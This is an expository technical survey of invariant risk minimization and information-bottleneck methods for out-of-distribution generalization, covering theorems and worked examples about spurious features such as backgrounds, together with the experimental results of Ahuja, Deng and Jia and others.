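Without the second line, this is ERM with equal weight on each environment. The constraint requires a separate optimization in every environment, so Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty in the practical version, IRMv1. They multiply the model's output by a number w, set w to 1, and measure how fast the loss in each environment would change if w changed slightly. A nonzero slope means that rescaling the output would reduce the loss in that environment, so the classifier is not optimal there. IRMv1 adds the squared slopes,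 multiplied by a constant λ, to the training loss.

They illustrate the constraint with a regression much like the earlier example from Pfister and colleagues, in which X₁ causes Y and Y causes X₂:

Y = X₁ + ε, X₂ = Y + η.

The variance of both X₁ and ε is 10 in one training environment and 20 in the other, while η always has variance 1. A regression on X₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments. A regression on X₂ alone has a coefficient of 0.95 in the first and 0.98 in the second. A regression on both variables has weights of 0.09 on X₁ and 0.91 on X₂ in the first environment, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Only the regression on X₁ both meets the constraint and predicts Y. The other two fit the training data better but, as in the earlier example, predict poorly when X₂ shifts.

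Arjovsky and colleagues prove a more general guarantee for linear regression. They assume that the label is a linear function of the invariant features plus noise that has mean zero and is independent of those features. The input is a linear mixture of invariant and spurious features, and the invariant ones can be recovered from it. The spurious features can correlate with the invariant features and the noise in any way.

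Suppose the input has d dimensions and the representation has rank r, meaning that it keeps r independent linear combinations of them. Each additional training environment rules out some of the representations that met the invariance constraint in the earlier ones. If there are more than d − r + d/r training environments and they differ enough from one another, a representation that meets the constraint in all of them also meets it in every other environment. With 100 input dimensions, this requires more than 199 environments if r is 1 and more than 52 if r is 50. *Invariant Risk Minimization* reports that two environments were often enough in experiments, but it does not prove a similar guarantee for nonlinear models.

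### When the whole input is already invariant

IRM can reject X₂ in the regression example because X₂ adds information about the label and its relation to the label varies across environments. It can reject the background that copies the label for the same reason. Suppose 25% of labels differ from the shape, and the background differs from the label 20% of the time in one environment and 10% in another. If the picture shows a camel on grass, the probability that its label is "cow" is 57% in the first environment and 75% in the second. No single set of probabilities is right in both, so a representation that keeps both the shape and the background violates the constraint. However, the best yes-or-no guess follows the background in both environments, so the constraint rules out this representation only if the loss scores probabilities.

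Now suppose the invariant features are fully informative. By definition, the label is independent of the whole input X once C is known, so in every environment

P^e(Y|X) = P^e(Y|C).

For a yes-or-no label, the right-hand side is the same in every environment because C is invariant, so the left-hand side must be too. If Φ is the identity map, which keeps the entire input, one classifier is therefore optimal in every environment. This representation meets IRM's constraint without removing the background.

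In classification with fully informative invariant features, IRM has the same solutions as ERM. One predictor achieves the lowest possible error in every environment, so any predictor with the lowest average error must also achieve the lowest error in each, and therefore meets the invariance constraint. More environments do not help, because the same predictor is optimal in each new one.

The best predictor from the whole input does not need the background, because P(Y|X) equals P(Y|C), so its output depends only on the shape wherever there are training data. But other predictors use the background and make exactly the same decisions on the training data. Neither the training error nor the invariance constraint distinguishes these predictors from one that uses only the shape.

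Arjovsky and colleagues partly anticipated this. Their paper ends with a dialogue in which two fictional graduate students, Eric and Irma, discuss the *realizable* case, where some available predictor makes no errors. This is the noise-free version of the fully informative case. Eric argues that ERM is especially useful there because the best invariant predictor has zero error in every environment, so it makes sense to look for zero training error. He adds that this would require data from many environments. He also makes an essential qualification, that the resulting predictor might be optimal only for the range of inputs covered in training.

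### A classifier with two weights

The problem already appears in the earlier two-dimensional example from Ahuja and colleagues, where the label equals the shape C and the background S (1 for grass, 0 for sand) usually copies it. The classifier computes

score = w_inv(C − ½) + w_spu(S − ½)

and returns "cow" if the score is at least zero. When shape and background agree, the size of the score is half of w_inv + w_spu. When they disagree, it is half of w_inv − w_spu. The shape determines the sign in both cases if w_inv is larger than the absolute value of w_spu, so every such pair of weights gives zero training error.

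With a weight of 1 on the shape and 0.9 on the background, the scores are:

| Picture | Score | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | +0.95 | Cow |
| Cow on sand | +0.05 | Cow |
| Camel on grass | −0.05 | Camel |
| Camel on sand | −0.95 | Camel |

The classifier is right on all four kinds of picture, so its error is zero however common each kind is. It is therefore optimal in every training environment and meets IRM's constraint, even though it gives the background almost as much weight as the shape.

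The practical penalty does not rule it out either. Networks usually train on *cross-entropy*, which scores predicted probabilities and equals log loss up to a constant factor. If both weights are multiplied by 100, rescaling this classifier's output hardly changes its cross-entropy. The squared slope of the cross-entropy with respect to this rescaling is about 0.00001 in an environment where the background is wrong 10% of the time and 0.00004 where it is wrong 20% of the time. Increasing both weights further in the same proportion brings both numbers closer to zero.

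This classifier would still label every picture correctly if the backgrounds were reversed, with all cows on sand and all camels on grass. It can fail when the background takes a value not seen in training. Suppose S measures how green the background is, and a camel stands on grass with S = 1.1, slightly greener than any in training. The score is then −0.5 + 0.9 × 0.6 = +0.04, and the classifier returns "cow". With a background weight of 0.1 instead of 0.9, S would have to reach 5.5 before this happened, and only a weight of zero prevents it for every possible background.

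### When features take new values

The *support* of a feature is the set of values it can take. Support overlap allows the frequencies of these values to change between training and test, but rules out new values. Ahuja and colleagues use support overlap to extend the two-weight example to any number of features, with labels that may be noisy. They assume that the invariant features are *strictly separable*, meaning that a gap separates the training examples on either side of the true decision boundary. They also assume that all features are bounded in training and that the invariant features take no new values at test.

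Under these assumptions, their Theorem 3 states that ERM and IRM both succeed if every combination of invariant and spurious features that can appear at test was also possible in training. Some of the solutions still put weight on spurious features, but this does no harm. If the spurious features can take arbitrary new values, both methods fail, meaning that their solutions include classifiers that go wrong in some new environment. The solution a training run reaches depends on the optimization method, which the theorem does not cover.

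The proof uses the gap between the classes. Suppose the true score of every training example is at least 1 away from zero and a spurious feature never exceeds 10 in absolute value. Adding this feature to the score with a weight of 0.05 changes the score by at most 0.5, so no training decision changes. At test time, a value above 20 could change some decisions. A wider gap between cows and camels makes the problem worse in this respect, because it allows more weight on the spurious feature without any training errors.

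An invariance constraint can fail to remove a spurious feature even when each feature's values, taken separately, overlap between training and test. *Counterfactual Supervision-based Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Deng and Jia, 2022) gives an example. The spurious feature is −1 for one label and 1 for the other in the first training environment, and −0.5 and 0.5 in the second. At test, the values are 1 and −1, so both appeared in training, but only with the opposite labels. The labels have no noise, so the invariant feature is fully informative. A classifier that uses only the sign of the spurious feature still meets IRM's constraint and is always right in training, but it is always wrong at test.

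The guarantee also assumes unlimited data. In Theorem 3, a combination that occurs once in a million pictures counts as part of the training support, but a training set of 10,000 pictures would probably not include it. A data set with hardly any cows on beaches can therefore behave as if it fails the condition, even though it meets it in theory.

### When no method can succeed

Theorem 2 shows why Theorem 3 requires the invariant features to stay within their training support. If the invariant features are bounded and strictly separable in training, and their values can change arbitrarily at test, every deterministic algorithm fails, including ERM and IRM. A deterministic algorithm always returns the same classifier from the same data.

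Suppose a plot of two invariant features, such as measurements of an animal's shape, has cows on one side of a straight line and camels on the other, with a gap between them. Because of the gap, one can tilt the line slightly without crossing any training example. The original and tilted lines assign the same labels to all the training data, so either could be the true boundary.

Suppose every training example is within 10 units of the origin and at least 1 unit from the true line. Rotating the line by almost 3 degrees about the origin still leaves it at least half a unit from every example. The wedge between the two lines is narrow near the training data but about 50 units wide at a distance of 1,000. If every animal in a new environment falls inside this wedge, the two lines give them opposite labels, and the training data don't show which is correct. An algorithm that chooses one line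 is wrong about every animal if the other is the true boundary and the labels have no noise. Infinitely many lines fit the training data, and the algorithm's choice can match at most one of them.

This argument does not involve spurious features. An algorithm that had discarded the background completely would face the same uncertainty about the shape, and Ahuja and colleagues note that the result also holds in the partially informative case. However, the theorem requires success in every conceivable environment, and Deng and Jia show that a method can still succeed in a particular environment with new values.

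### Why linear regression escapes

The table shows when every solution is guaranteed to perform as well as possible in all environments, according to Ahuja and colleagues' summary. IRM's guarantee for regression assumes that there are enough training environments and that they differ sufficiently.

| Task | Invariant features | What can take new values at test | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | Fully informative | Both kinds of feature | Yes | Yes |
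| Linear regression | Partially informative | Both kinds of feature | No | Yes |
| Linear classification | Either | Invariant features | No | No |
| Linear classification | Either | Spurious features only | No | No |
| Linear classification | Fully informative | Neither, including combinations | Yes | Yes |
| Linear classification | Partially informative | Neither, including combinations | No | Yes |

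In regression with fully informative features, the whole input also meets IRM's constraint, yet even ERM succeeds. Squared error depends on the exact value of a prediction, whereas classification error depends only on which side of the threshold it falls. Suppose a model predicts the label in the cow-and-camel example with

½ + 0.6(C − ½) + 0.4(S − ½).

For a cow on sand, the model predicts 0.6. This classifies the cow correctly because it is above ½, but it is 0.4 below the true label of 1, so the squared error is not zero. The squared error is zero only when the weight is 1 on the shape and 0 on the background, so the data allow only one best regression, even though they allow infinitely many best classifiers.

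New values are also less of a problem in regression. If the relation is linear, its coefficients are the same everywhere, so a model that learns them from a limited range of data can extend the line to any distance. Ahuja and colleagues show that the IRM guarantee holds even when the training features are bounded and those in new environments take any value. In classification, by contrast, the training data do not fully determine the angle of the boundary, and the effect of a small error in that angle grows with distance.

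Training a classifier with squared error does not solve the problem in general. It works in the example because C has only two values, so the label is a linear function of C. Suppose instead that C is equally likely to be −3, −1, 1 or 3, the label is the sign of C, and the background matches the label 90% of the time. The background still adds no information once C is known, but a straight line fits the jump from −1 to 1 poorly, and the background helps correct the fit. The best linear regression gives the background a weight of 0.33 when it is wrong 10% of the time and 0.17 when it is wrong 20% of the time. IRM could detect this difference between environments, but the difference arises because a linear model cannot represent the sign of C.

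Label noise can also help when a model predicts probabilities. If 25% of the labels in the two-weight example are flipped at random, every classifier with w_inv above |w_spu| still has the lowest possible error rate, 25%. But cross-entropy now has a single minimum, where the predicted probabilities are 75% and 25% and the background has no weight. Without label noise, cross-entropy has no minimum, because scaling up any perfect classifier brings the loss ever closer to zero, so the background's weight is left undetermined.

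### Other criticisms of IRM

IRM also has faults that do not depend on fully informative features. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021), show that its practical linear form can miss natural invariances, even in very simple problems modeled on those that motivated IRM, and can then do worse than ERM in new environments. They trace this to a large gap between the linear form and the full nonlinear constraint. Arjovsky and colleagues had already noted that a linear check can give a zero penalty to a predictor that is not invariant, but left open whether the training loss would always exclude such predictors. Kamath and colleagues also show that IRM can find the right invariance and still learn a worse predictor than necessary, because the loss itself varies between environments.

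*The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski, 2020) analyzes classification with partially informative features. Ahuja and colleagues credit it with showing that IRM succeeds in this setting when the supports of both the invariant and the spurious features overlap completely, but they also cite it among the critiques of IRM. Among the criticisms they mention are that the IRMv1 penalty fails in nonlinear models and that its strength is hard to choose. They acknowledge that these problems also affect their own method, which adds an information bottleneck to the same penalty.

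## Adding an information bottleneck

An invariance constraint cannot distinguish a classifier that uses only the animal's shape from one that also uses the background, because both make the same decisions on the training data. Ahuja and colleagues add a second criterion, which favors the model that keeps less information about the input when two models predict the label equally well. This criterion favors the shape-only classifier because it discards the background.

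The criterion comes from *The Information Bottleneck Method* (Tishby, Pereira and Bialek, 2000). A good representation T of the input X has as little mutual information with X as possible while preserving the information about the label Y. One common way to balance the two goals is to maximize

I(T;Y) − β I(X;T),

where β is the price of each bit that T keeps about the input. If a network computes T from X without any randomness, so that T = Φ(X), then nothing about T remains uncertain once X is known, and I(X;Φ(X)) equals the entropy H(Φ(X)). Compressing the input then means reducing the entropy of the representation.

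### Why the background costs bits

In the two-dimensional example, the label equals the shape C, and the background S matches the shape 90% of the time. Ahuja and colleagues compare three representations:

| What the representation keeps | Entropy | Lowest error in training |
|---|---|---|
| Shape and background | 1.47 bits | 0% |
| Shape only | 1.00 bit | 0% |
| Background only | 1.00 bit | 10% |

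Keeping the background as well as the shape adds 0.47 bits to the representation without improving the prediction. The background alone has the same entropy as the shape, but predictions from it are sometimes wrong. Only the shape has both the lowest entropy and zero error, so the bottleneck selects it without needing an invariance constraint or environment labels for the pictures.

The two-weight classifier from the same example can be compared in the same way. With a weight of 1 on the shape and 0.9 on the background, its score takes four different values and has an entropy of 1.47 bits. With no weight on the background, the score takes two values and has an entropy of 1 bit. Both versions give the same final answers, "cow" or "camel", so the entropy of the answers is 1 bit either way. A penalty on that entropy would therefore not favor either version. The penalty has to apply to the score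 or to something the network computes earlier.

### When compression needs invariance

A spurious feature can also be compact. In another example from Ahuja and colleagues, the two invariant features are independent fair coin flips. The label is 1 if exactly one of them is 1, except that some labels are flipped at random. A spurious feature copies the labels, including the flipped ones, with an error rate that varies between environments.

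Suppose 25% of labels are flipped and the spurious feature differs from the label 10% of the time. The spurious feature has lower entropy than the two invariant features together (1 bit versus 2) and allows higher accuracy (90% versus 75%), so a bottleneck would select it. An invariance constraint rejects it because its relation to the label varies between environments. The invariant features are only partially informative here, since the spurious feature carries information about which labels were flipped.

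A third example needs both criteria. The label is a noisy copy of the shape. One spurious feature copies the shape, and another copies the label. The invariance constraint rules out the feature that copies the label but allows a representation that keeps both the shape and the feature that copies it. The bottleneck then removes the feature that copies the shape because it takes up bits without improving the prediction. Ordinary training would use the feature that copies the label because it lowers the training loss, and so would a bottleneck without the invariance constraint.

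### From entropy to variance

Ahuja and colleagues combine the two criteria in a method called IB-IRM. It selects the predictor whose output has the lowest entropy among those that satisfy IRM's invariance constraint and have an average training risk below a threshold. IB-ERM is the same method without the invariance constraint.

For continuous outputs, the appropriate quantity is *differential entropy*, which replaces the sum in the definition of entropy with an integral over the probability density. Unlike ordinary entropy, it has no lower limit, and it falls whenever the output shrinks. Halving every weight of a classifier leaves its decisions unchanged but reduces the differential entropy by 1 bit. A method that simply minimized it would shrink the weights towards zero. Ahuja and colleagues prevent this in their theory by adding a little noise to the output and setting a minimum size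 for the weights.

Differential entropy is also hard to optimize, so in practice they minimize an upper bound. Among all distributions with a given variance, the normal distribution has the largest differential entropy, so the entropy of an output with variance v is at most ½ log₂(2πe·v) bits. The training objective then becomes

Σ_e [R^e(Φ) + λ·(slope in e)² + γ·Var(Φ)],

where the middle term is the IRMv1 penalty and Var(Φ) is the variance of the output over all environments together. IB-ERM sets λ to zero.

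Lower variance does not imply lower entropy. For example, a classifier could compute the score w_inv·C + w_spu·S, where the shape C and the background S are each coded as +1 or −1. With the shape's weight fixed at 1, the score has a variance of 1 if the background has no weight and 3.25 if its weight is 0.9, and the entropy is also lower without the background. But the variance is lowest, at 0.36, when the background's weight is −0.8. That classifier still makes no training errors, and its entropy is 1.47 bits, the same as for any other classifier of this kind that uses the background. Minimizing variance alone would therefore select a classifier that relies heavily on the background, but in the opposite direction.

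The penalty works in this example because of how it interacts with the loss. Let a = w_inv + w_spu be the size of the score when shape and background agree, and d = w_inv − w_spu its size when they disagree. With *exponential loss*, which charges e^(−m) for a correct score of size m, the objective of IB-ERM is

0.9(e^(−a) + γa²) + 0.1(e^(−d) + γd²).

The two brackets contain the same function, so the same value minimizes both. At the minimum, a equals d, which means w_spu is zero. The penalty increases the loss when scores are large, and the network can no longer reduce the total loss by being more confident about cows on grass than about cows on sand.

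This explanation assumes a noiseless label and binary features. For more general data, Ahuja and colleagues rely on experiments, some by other researchers, in which variance was an effective substitute for entropy.

### What the guarantee assumes

Their Theorem 4 has one part for each kind of invariant feature, and both parts concern exact solutions of the problem with entropy rather than variance. The first part covers linear classification with fully informative features. As in Theorem 3, the invariant features must be bounded, with a gap between the classes, and must take no new values at test. In every training environment, the spurious features must also satisfy

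S = A·C + W,

where A is a fixed matrix and W is bounded noise with mean zero. The proof also requires W to be independent of C. Under these conditions, every solution of IB-ERM and IB-IRM performs as well as possible in all environments, even if the spurious features take arbitrary new values. ERM and IRM still have solutions that fail.

The proof starts with a classifier that gives the spurious features some weight b and makes no avoidable errors in training. Its score can be rewritten as

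a·C + b·S = (a + bA)·C + b·W.

Removing the term b·W leaves a score that depends only on C and still gives the right answer. For a cow, the original score was at least zero for every value of the noise. The noise has mean zero, so b·W was zero or negative for some of these values, and removing it there leaves a score of at least zero. The same argument works for a camel with the signs reversed.

The new score also has lower entropy, because adding independent noise increases entropy. Suppose C is −2 or 2 and W is −1 or 1, all with equal probability, and S = C + W. The score C + 0.5S equals 1.5C + 0.5W, which takes four equally likely values, so its entropy is 2 bits. Without the noise term 0.5W, it takes two values and its entropy is 1 bit. The original classifier therefore cannot have been a solution, so every solution gives the spurious features no weight. Every solution also classifies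 all the training values of C correctly, and C takes no other values at test.

This argument does not use the invariance constraint, so IB-ERM succeeds too. Common penalties on the size of the weights do not give the same guarantee. Ahuja and colleagues point out that a penalty favoring many zero weights acts on the input's coordinates, such as pixels, and each coordinate may mix shape and background.

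The assumption about S is restrictive. The two-dimensional example does not satisfy it, because the error in the background depends on the animal. A wrong background is too low for a cow and too high for a camel. The theorem therefore does not cover that example, although the direct comparison of entropies does. More importantly, S = A·C + W makes the spurious features a noisy version of the invariant ones, so using them always adds noise to the score.

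The second part of Theorem 4 covers linear regression with partially informative features. If there are enough environments and they differ sufficiently, IRM and IB-IRM succeed, while ERM and IB-ERM fail. A predictor that ignores the input is perfectly stable and has no entropy, so the risk threshold must be low enough to exclude it.

IB-IRM is the only one of the four methods that succeeds in both parts. Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommend it when nobody knows whether the invariant features are fully or partially informative.

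### How quickly the background loses its weight

In the two-dimensional example, gradient descent eventually reduces the background's share of the weight to zero even without a penalty. Theorem 5 shows how much the bottleneck speeds this up, as measured by the ratio |w_spu/w_inv|. The theorem assumes exponential loss and continuous-time gradient descent, an idealization with infinitely small steps.

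With a background that matches the shape 90% of the time and γ = 0.58, Ahuja and colleagues calculate that the ratio is at least 0.09 under ERM at a time when it has fallen to 0.001 or less under IB-ERM. The full difference is larger than these bounds suggest. Starting from zero weights, ERM's scores after time t are

a = ln(1 + 1.8t), d = ln(1 + 0.2t).

Without the penalty, the difference between the two scores approaches ln 9, or about 2.2, and the ratio falls only because their sum grows logarithmically. The ratio takes about 6 billion units of time to reach 0.05 and about 10⁴⁸ to reach 0.01. With the penalty, both scores approach 0.52 exponentially fast, and the ratio falls below 0.001 in fewer than 20 units.

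So if a model still uses the background after ordinary training, the cause may be limited training time rather than a lack of information in the data. The theorem covers only the bottleneck penalty. Ahuja and colleagues leave the analysis of combining it with the invariance penalty to future work, though they ran gradient descent on the combination in experiments.

### Tests on cows, camels and colored digits

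The experiments use several small problems from *Linear Unit-Tests for Invariance Discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021). Example 2 is a version of the cow-and-camel problem with several measurements of the animal and several of the background. The background matches the animal in 95%, 97% and 99% of cases in the three training environments, and cows make up 30%, 50% and 70% of the animals. The animal measurements alone determine the label, so the invariant features are fully informative. But the animal measurements are 100 times smaller than the background measurements, so a model needs much larger weights to use them.

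Two other datasets consist of colored digits. The first is the original Colored MNIST, in which the color follows the noisy label and the invariant features are only partially informative. The second has ten classes, one for each digit, and each digit has its own color. The color always matches the digit in one training environment, while 10% of the images in the other have a random color. At test time, all images have a random color. The color depends only on the digit, so it adds no information once the digit is known.

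Two other data sets use photographs. One consists of camera-trap pictures from Beery and colleagues' collection, with one location held out for testing. The other consists of objects from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, placed on colored backgrounds. In training, each class appears on its own background color 80% of the time, and the test colors never appear in training. Ahuja and colleagues treat both data sets as fully informative because they assume that the people who labeled the objects did not need the background.

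| Data | Measure | ERM | IB-ERM | IRM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 2, three environments | Error | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 0.00 |
| Example 2, six environments | Error | 0.37 | 0.02 | 0.46 | 0.43 |
| Ten-color digits (fully informative) | Accuracy | 60.3% | 71.8% | 61.5% | 71.8% |
| Camera traps | Accuracy | 49.8% | 56.4% | 54.6% | 54.1% |
| COCO with colored backgrounds | Accuracy | 22.7% | 31.7% | 18.5% | 25.1% |
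| Colored MNIST (partially informative) | Accuracy | 16.8% | 50.2% | 67.0% | 67.7% |

IB-ERM beat ERM on every fully informative data set and almost eliminated the errors on Example 2, but its improvements elsewhere were less impressive. On the ten-color digits, an *oracle*, a model trained on data without the spurious correlation, scored 99.0%, and IB-ERM closed only about 30% of the gap between ERM and that score. Ahuja and colleagues nevertheless describe IB-ERM as close to the oracle. The camera-trap result comes from one test location and three training runs, and ERM's accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.4 points.

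The results for IB-IRM are also weaker than Theorem 4 would suggest. With six environments, its error on Example 2 was 0.43, almost as high as IRM's, although the bottleneck penalty alone reduced the error to 0.02. The theorem describes exact solutions, but training balances two penalties whose strengths someone must choose. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that better tuning would help IB-IRM on COCO, where it also did worse than IB-ERM. These results weaken the case for using IB-IRM as a safe default when the type of invariant feature is unknown.

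Theorem 4 concerns spurious features that take new values at test, which neither Example 2 nor the ten-color digits includes. About 2,000 of the 40,000 training digits have random colors, enough for every digit to appear in every color. In Example 2, between 1% and 5% of the animals stand on the wrong background. By Theorem 3, a linear classifier with the lowest possible training error would need no bottleneck if every test combination also occurs in training. ERM's poor results on these data are therefore due more to limited data and slow learning, as in Theorem 5. The COCO backgrounds take new values at test, and IB-ERM gained 9 points there but reached only 31.7% accuracy.

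### What tuning reveals

Researchers usually choose the strength of each penalty by training several models and keeping the one that does best on held-out data. The Colored MNIST results in the table come from models chosen with data from the *test* environment, where the colors are reversed. When Ahuja and colleagues chose models with held-out data from the training environments instead, every method scored below 20%, including IRM and IB-IRM.

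Whether training accuracy can be used to select an invariant model depends on how informative the invariant features are. In the training environments, a model that uses color is right about 85% of the time, while one that uses only the digit can be right at most 75% of the time, so selection by training accuracy rejects the invariant model. If the invariant features are fully informative, the invariant model is as accurate as any other in training, so selection by training accuracy does not rule it out. On the ten-color digits, IB-ERM scored about 72% whether the tuning data came from the training or the test environments.

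Tuning on test data is also why IB-ERM's 50.2% accuracy on Colored MNIST is not a partial success. Random guessing would score 50% on this two-class problem, so although the result beats the 16.8% of a model that follows the reversed colors, it is no evidence that the network learned to read the digits.

Deng and Jia ran the same methods on digits colored by the same rules. ERM and IB-ERM both scored 9.9%, almost exactly what a model would get from color alone. IRM scored 20.4%, and IB-IRM scored 43.8% with a standard deviation of 12.5 points. IB-IRM again beat IRM, but both scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

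### Calibration across environments

Yoshida and Naganuma (2024), in *Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration*, tested IB-IRM in another way, using calibration. A model is *calibrated* if its confidence matches its accuracy, so it is right in 80% of cases where it is 80% confident. A model whose output has the same relation to the label in every environment should be calibrated to the same degree in all of them, so variation in calibration between environments is a sign that the model is not invariant.

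They compared ERM with IRMv1, IB-IRM and three other versions of IRM on Colored MNIST, rotated digits and two image collections with mixed styles or sources, PACS and VLCS. On the last three data sets, they stopped training at a chosen validation accuracy so that the methods would have similar test accuracy. Averaged over these three, the variance of the calibration error between environments was 9.4 for IB-IRM, 13.4 for ERM and 31.1 for IRMv1. They describe IB-IRM as the most consistent method, but another version, IRM Game, had a slightly lower variance of 9.2. IB-IRM had the lowest average variance on two other measures of calibration.

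IB-IRM's better consistency did not come with better accuracy. It averaged 76.8% in the test environments, compared with 77.4% for ERM and 78.1% for IRMv1, although the matched stopping rule allows only small differences in accuracy.

On Colored MNIST, strengthening the bottleneck penalty improved both test accuracy and calibration. Yoshida and Naganuma suggest that low entropy keeps the model simple and prevents overconfidence. That agrees with the calculation above, in which the variance penalty worked by discouraging large scores. It also means consistent calibration is weak evidence that a model ignores spurious features, since a generally less confident model could show the same pattern. These experiments also don't settle how the bottleneck performs with fully informative features. Colored MNIST is partially informative, and in the other data sets the environments differ mainly in their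 mix of styles, angles or sources rather than in a correlation with the label.

### When the spurious feature is simpler

The bottleneck favors whatever predicts the label with the least entropy. Deng and Jia constructed two examples in which that is the spurious feature. Their first example reverses the relation assumed in Theorem 4. Instead of S being a noisy version of C, the invariant feature is a noisy version of the spurious one, C = S + W:

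| Environment | Spurious feature S | Invariant feature C | Label before any noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | −2 | −3 or −1 | 0 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 1 or 3 | 1 |
| Test | 1 | −1 or 3 | 0 or 1 |

The label is 1 if C is at least zero, apart from random flips with a fixed probability. The sign of S matches the sign of C in both training environments, so a classifier that uses only S has the lowest possible error and satisfies the invariance constraint. S is also constant within each environment, so its entropy there is zero, compared with 1 bit for C. IB-IRM therefore selects S. At test time, S is always positive, and the classifier is wrong half the time.

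The invariant feature is fully informative in this example. The label depends only on C and on flips that are independent of S, so S adds no information about the label once C is known. The invariant feature also takes no new values at test time. But the example is extreme because, apart from label noise, each training environment contains only one class, as if all the cows came from one country and all the camels from the other.

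The second example, described earlier, avoids this. The sign of its spurious feature always matches the label in training but is reversed at test. The invariant feature is equally likely to be −4, −3, −2, 2, 3 or 4, and its sign determines the label. The invariant feature has an entropy of log₂ 6, or 2.58 bits, while the spurious feature takes two values in each environment and has an entropy of 1 bit. Both separate the classes perfectly, so the bottleneck selects the spurious feature because it has lower entropy.

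The invariant feature is fully informative in this second example only if the labels have no noise. S follows the label itself, so if 25% of the labels were flipped, S would reveal which ones and add 0.81 bits to the information C provides.

Deng and Jia prove a general version of this failure. If the spurious features separate the classes perfectly across all the training environments and have lower entropy than the invariant features in each environment, then ERM, IRM, IB-ERM and IB-IRM all fail, whatever the risk threshold. Perfect separation is easier with many spurious features than when the background is one number, where a single cow on sand can rule it out. Deng and Jia argue that, if the spurious features follow the label as in their second example, separation is likely whenever the number of training environments is less than half the number of spurious dimensions. For a picture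 with 100 background features, that would mean fewer than 50 environments.

Their experiments show that the bottleneck can make ordinary training worse. In all three of their synthetic problems, the label is a noise-free function of the invariant features, which are therefore fully informative. With three training environments, the results were:

| Problem | ERM | IB-ERM | IB-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|
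| Cows and camels, background always matches; invariant features have lower entropy | 0.45 | 0.22 | 0.23 |
| Spurious features have lower entropy | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Spurious features have lower entropy, but invariant features separate the classes by a wider gap | 0.18 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the last problem, ERM mostly relied on the invariant features because the gap between the classes was wide. Adding the bottleneck shifted the model towards the simpler spurious features, and its error rose from 0.18 to chance level.

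When a spurious feature separates the classes as well as the invariant feature does, choosing the one with less entropy works only if the invariant feature is simpler. Theorem 4 includes this among its assumptions, but it may often be false for photographs. A few numbers can describe the color of a pasture, whereas the appearance of a cow varies with breed, pose and distance from the camera.

### Labels that the input determines

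*Caveats for Information Bottleneck in Deterministic Scenarios* (Kolchinsky, Tracey and Van Kuyk, 2019) shows that the bottleneck's usual trade-off between compression and prediction breaks down when the input determines the label exactly. The noise-free cow-and-camel example is one such case.

A representation T cannot contain more information about the label than it contains about the input, and it cannot contain more than the H(Y) bits that the label has. If Y is a function of X, the most information about the label that T can have is

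I(T;Y) = min(I(X;T), H(Y)).

Each bit kept about the input can supply one bit about the label, up to H(Y) bits, and further bits supply none. The best choice is therefore to keep exactly H(Y) bits when the penalty β per bit is between 0 and 1, and to keep nothing when β is above 1. Changing β cannot produce a moderate amount of compression. The representations on this curve can also be trivial. One of them equals the label half the time and is blank otherwise, which yields half of the available information but doesn't show which features matter. Kolchinsky and colleagues find that the same problems arise approximately when the label is nearly a function of the input.

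One proposed remedy is to replace I(X;T) with its square, so that each further bit adds more to the penalty than the last. Different weights on the penalty then lead to different amounts of compression. *The Convex Information Bottleneck Lagrangian* (Rodríguez Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund, 2020) extends this remedy to a family of functions that rise ever more steeply with I(X;T).

The failure of the trade-off does not directly affect IB-ERM. In its theoretical form, IB-ERM sets a limit on the error instead of a penalty on each bit. In practice it penalizes variance, and in the two-dimensional example a larger γ reduces the scores gradually. But the remedies do not address another problem. The most compressed representation that still predicts perfectly is a copy of the label, and many different features can produce that copy.

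The classifier with a weight of 1 on the shape and 0.9 on the background has a representation with an entropy of 1.47 bits. If the network applies the threshold inside its representation, so that the representation is 0 or 1, the entropy falls to 1 bit. A network that uses only the shape has the same entropy and the same outputs on all the training data. The two networks differ only for backgrounds outside the training range, so no measure of entropy on the training data can distinguish them.

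The proof of Theorem 4 avoids this problem because it covers linear models and measures entropy before the threshold, where noise from the background still affects the score. Deep networks apply nonlinear steps in every layer, so the penalty's effect can depend on which layer it is applied to. On both sets of colored digits, Ahuja and colleagues found that applying the penalty to the last hidden layer worked much better than applying it to the output, as their theory does.

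## The view that ordinary training is enough if its biases are corrected

An information bottleneck changes what training looks for. Other researchers keep the goal of ordinary training and ask why networks fail to reach it.

When the invariant features C are fully informative, P^e(Y|X) equals P(Y|C) in every environment, so it does no harm that ERM pools the environments. In the pooled data,

P(Y|X) = Σ_e P(e|X) P^e(Y|X) = P(Y|C),

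because this is a weighted average of identical terms. Average cross-entropy is lowest for a predictor that outputs P(Y|X), so the ideal result of ordinary training already ignores the background. Reaching it takes no environment labels and no penalty. Statisticians call this situation *covariate shift*: the mix of inputs changes between environments, but P(Y|X) does not.

The argument assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to represent P(Y|X), and support overlap. It does not apply to partially informative features, where ERM learns the wrong predictor even with unlimited data.

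### How much data ERM and IRM need

Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, compared the amounts of data that ERM and IRM need to approach this ideal. (Kartik Ahuja wrote this paper with a different team from the later one on the information bottleneck.) Suppose training chooses from a finite set of |H| predictors that includes the ideal one, and the loss never exceeds L. To come within ν of the lowest possible risk, except with probability δ, it is enough for ERM to have

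(8L²/ν²) ln(2|H|/δ)

examples. For IRM, it is enough to have the larger of

(8L²/ν²) ln(4|H|/δ) and (16L′⁴/ε²) ln(2/δ),

where L′ limits the slopes that IRM penalizes and ε is the largest penalty it tolerates. With a million predictors, L and L′ equal to 1, ν and ε equal to 0.1, and δ equal to 5%, ERM needs about 14,000 examples and IRM about 14,600. These numbers are sufficient rather than necessary, so they do not prove that the methods perform equally well, but they give no reason to prefer IRM.

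When the spurious feature is an effect of the label or shares a hidden cause with it, ERM converges to a predictor that uses the spurious feature. For linear and polynomial models, IRM instead comes close to the invariant predictor if there are enough environments and they vary enough.

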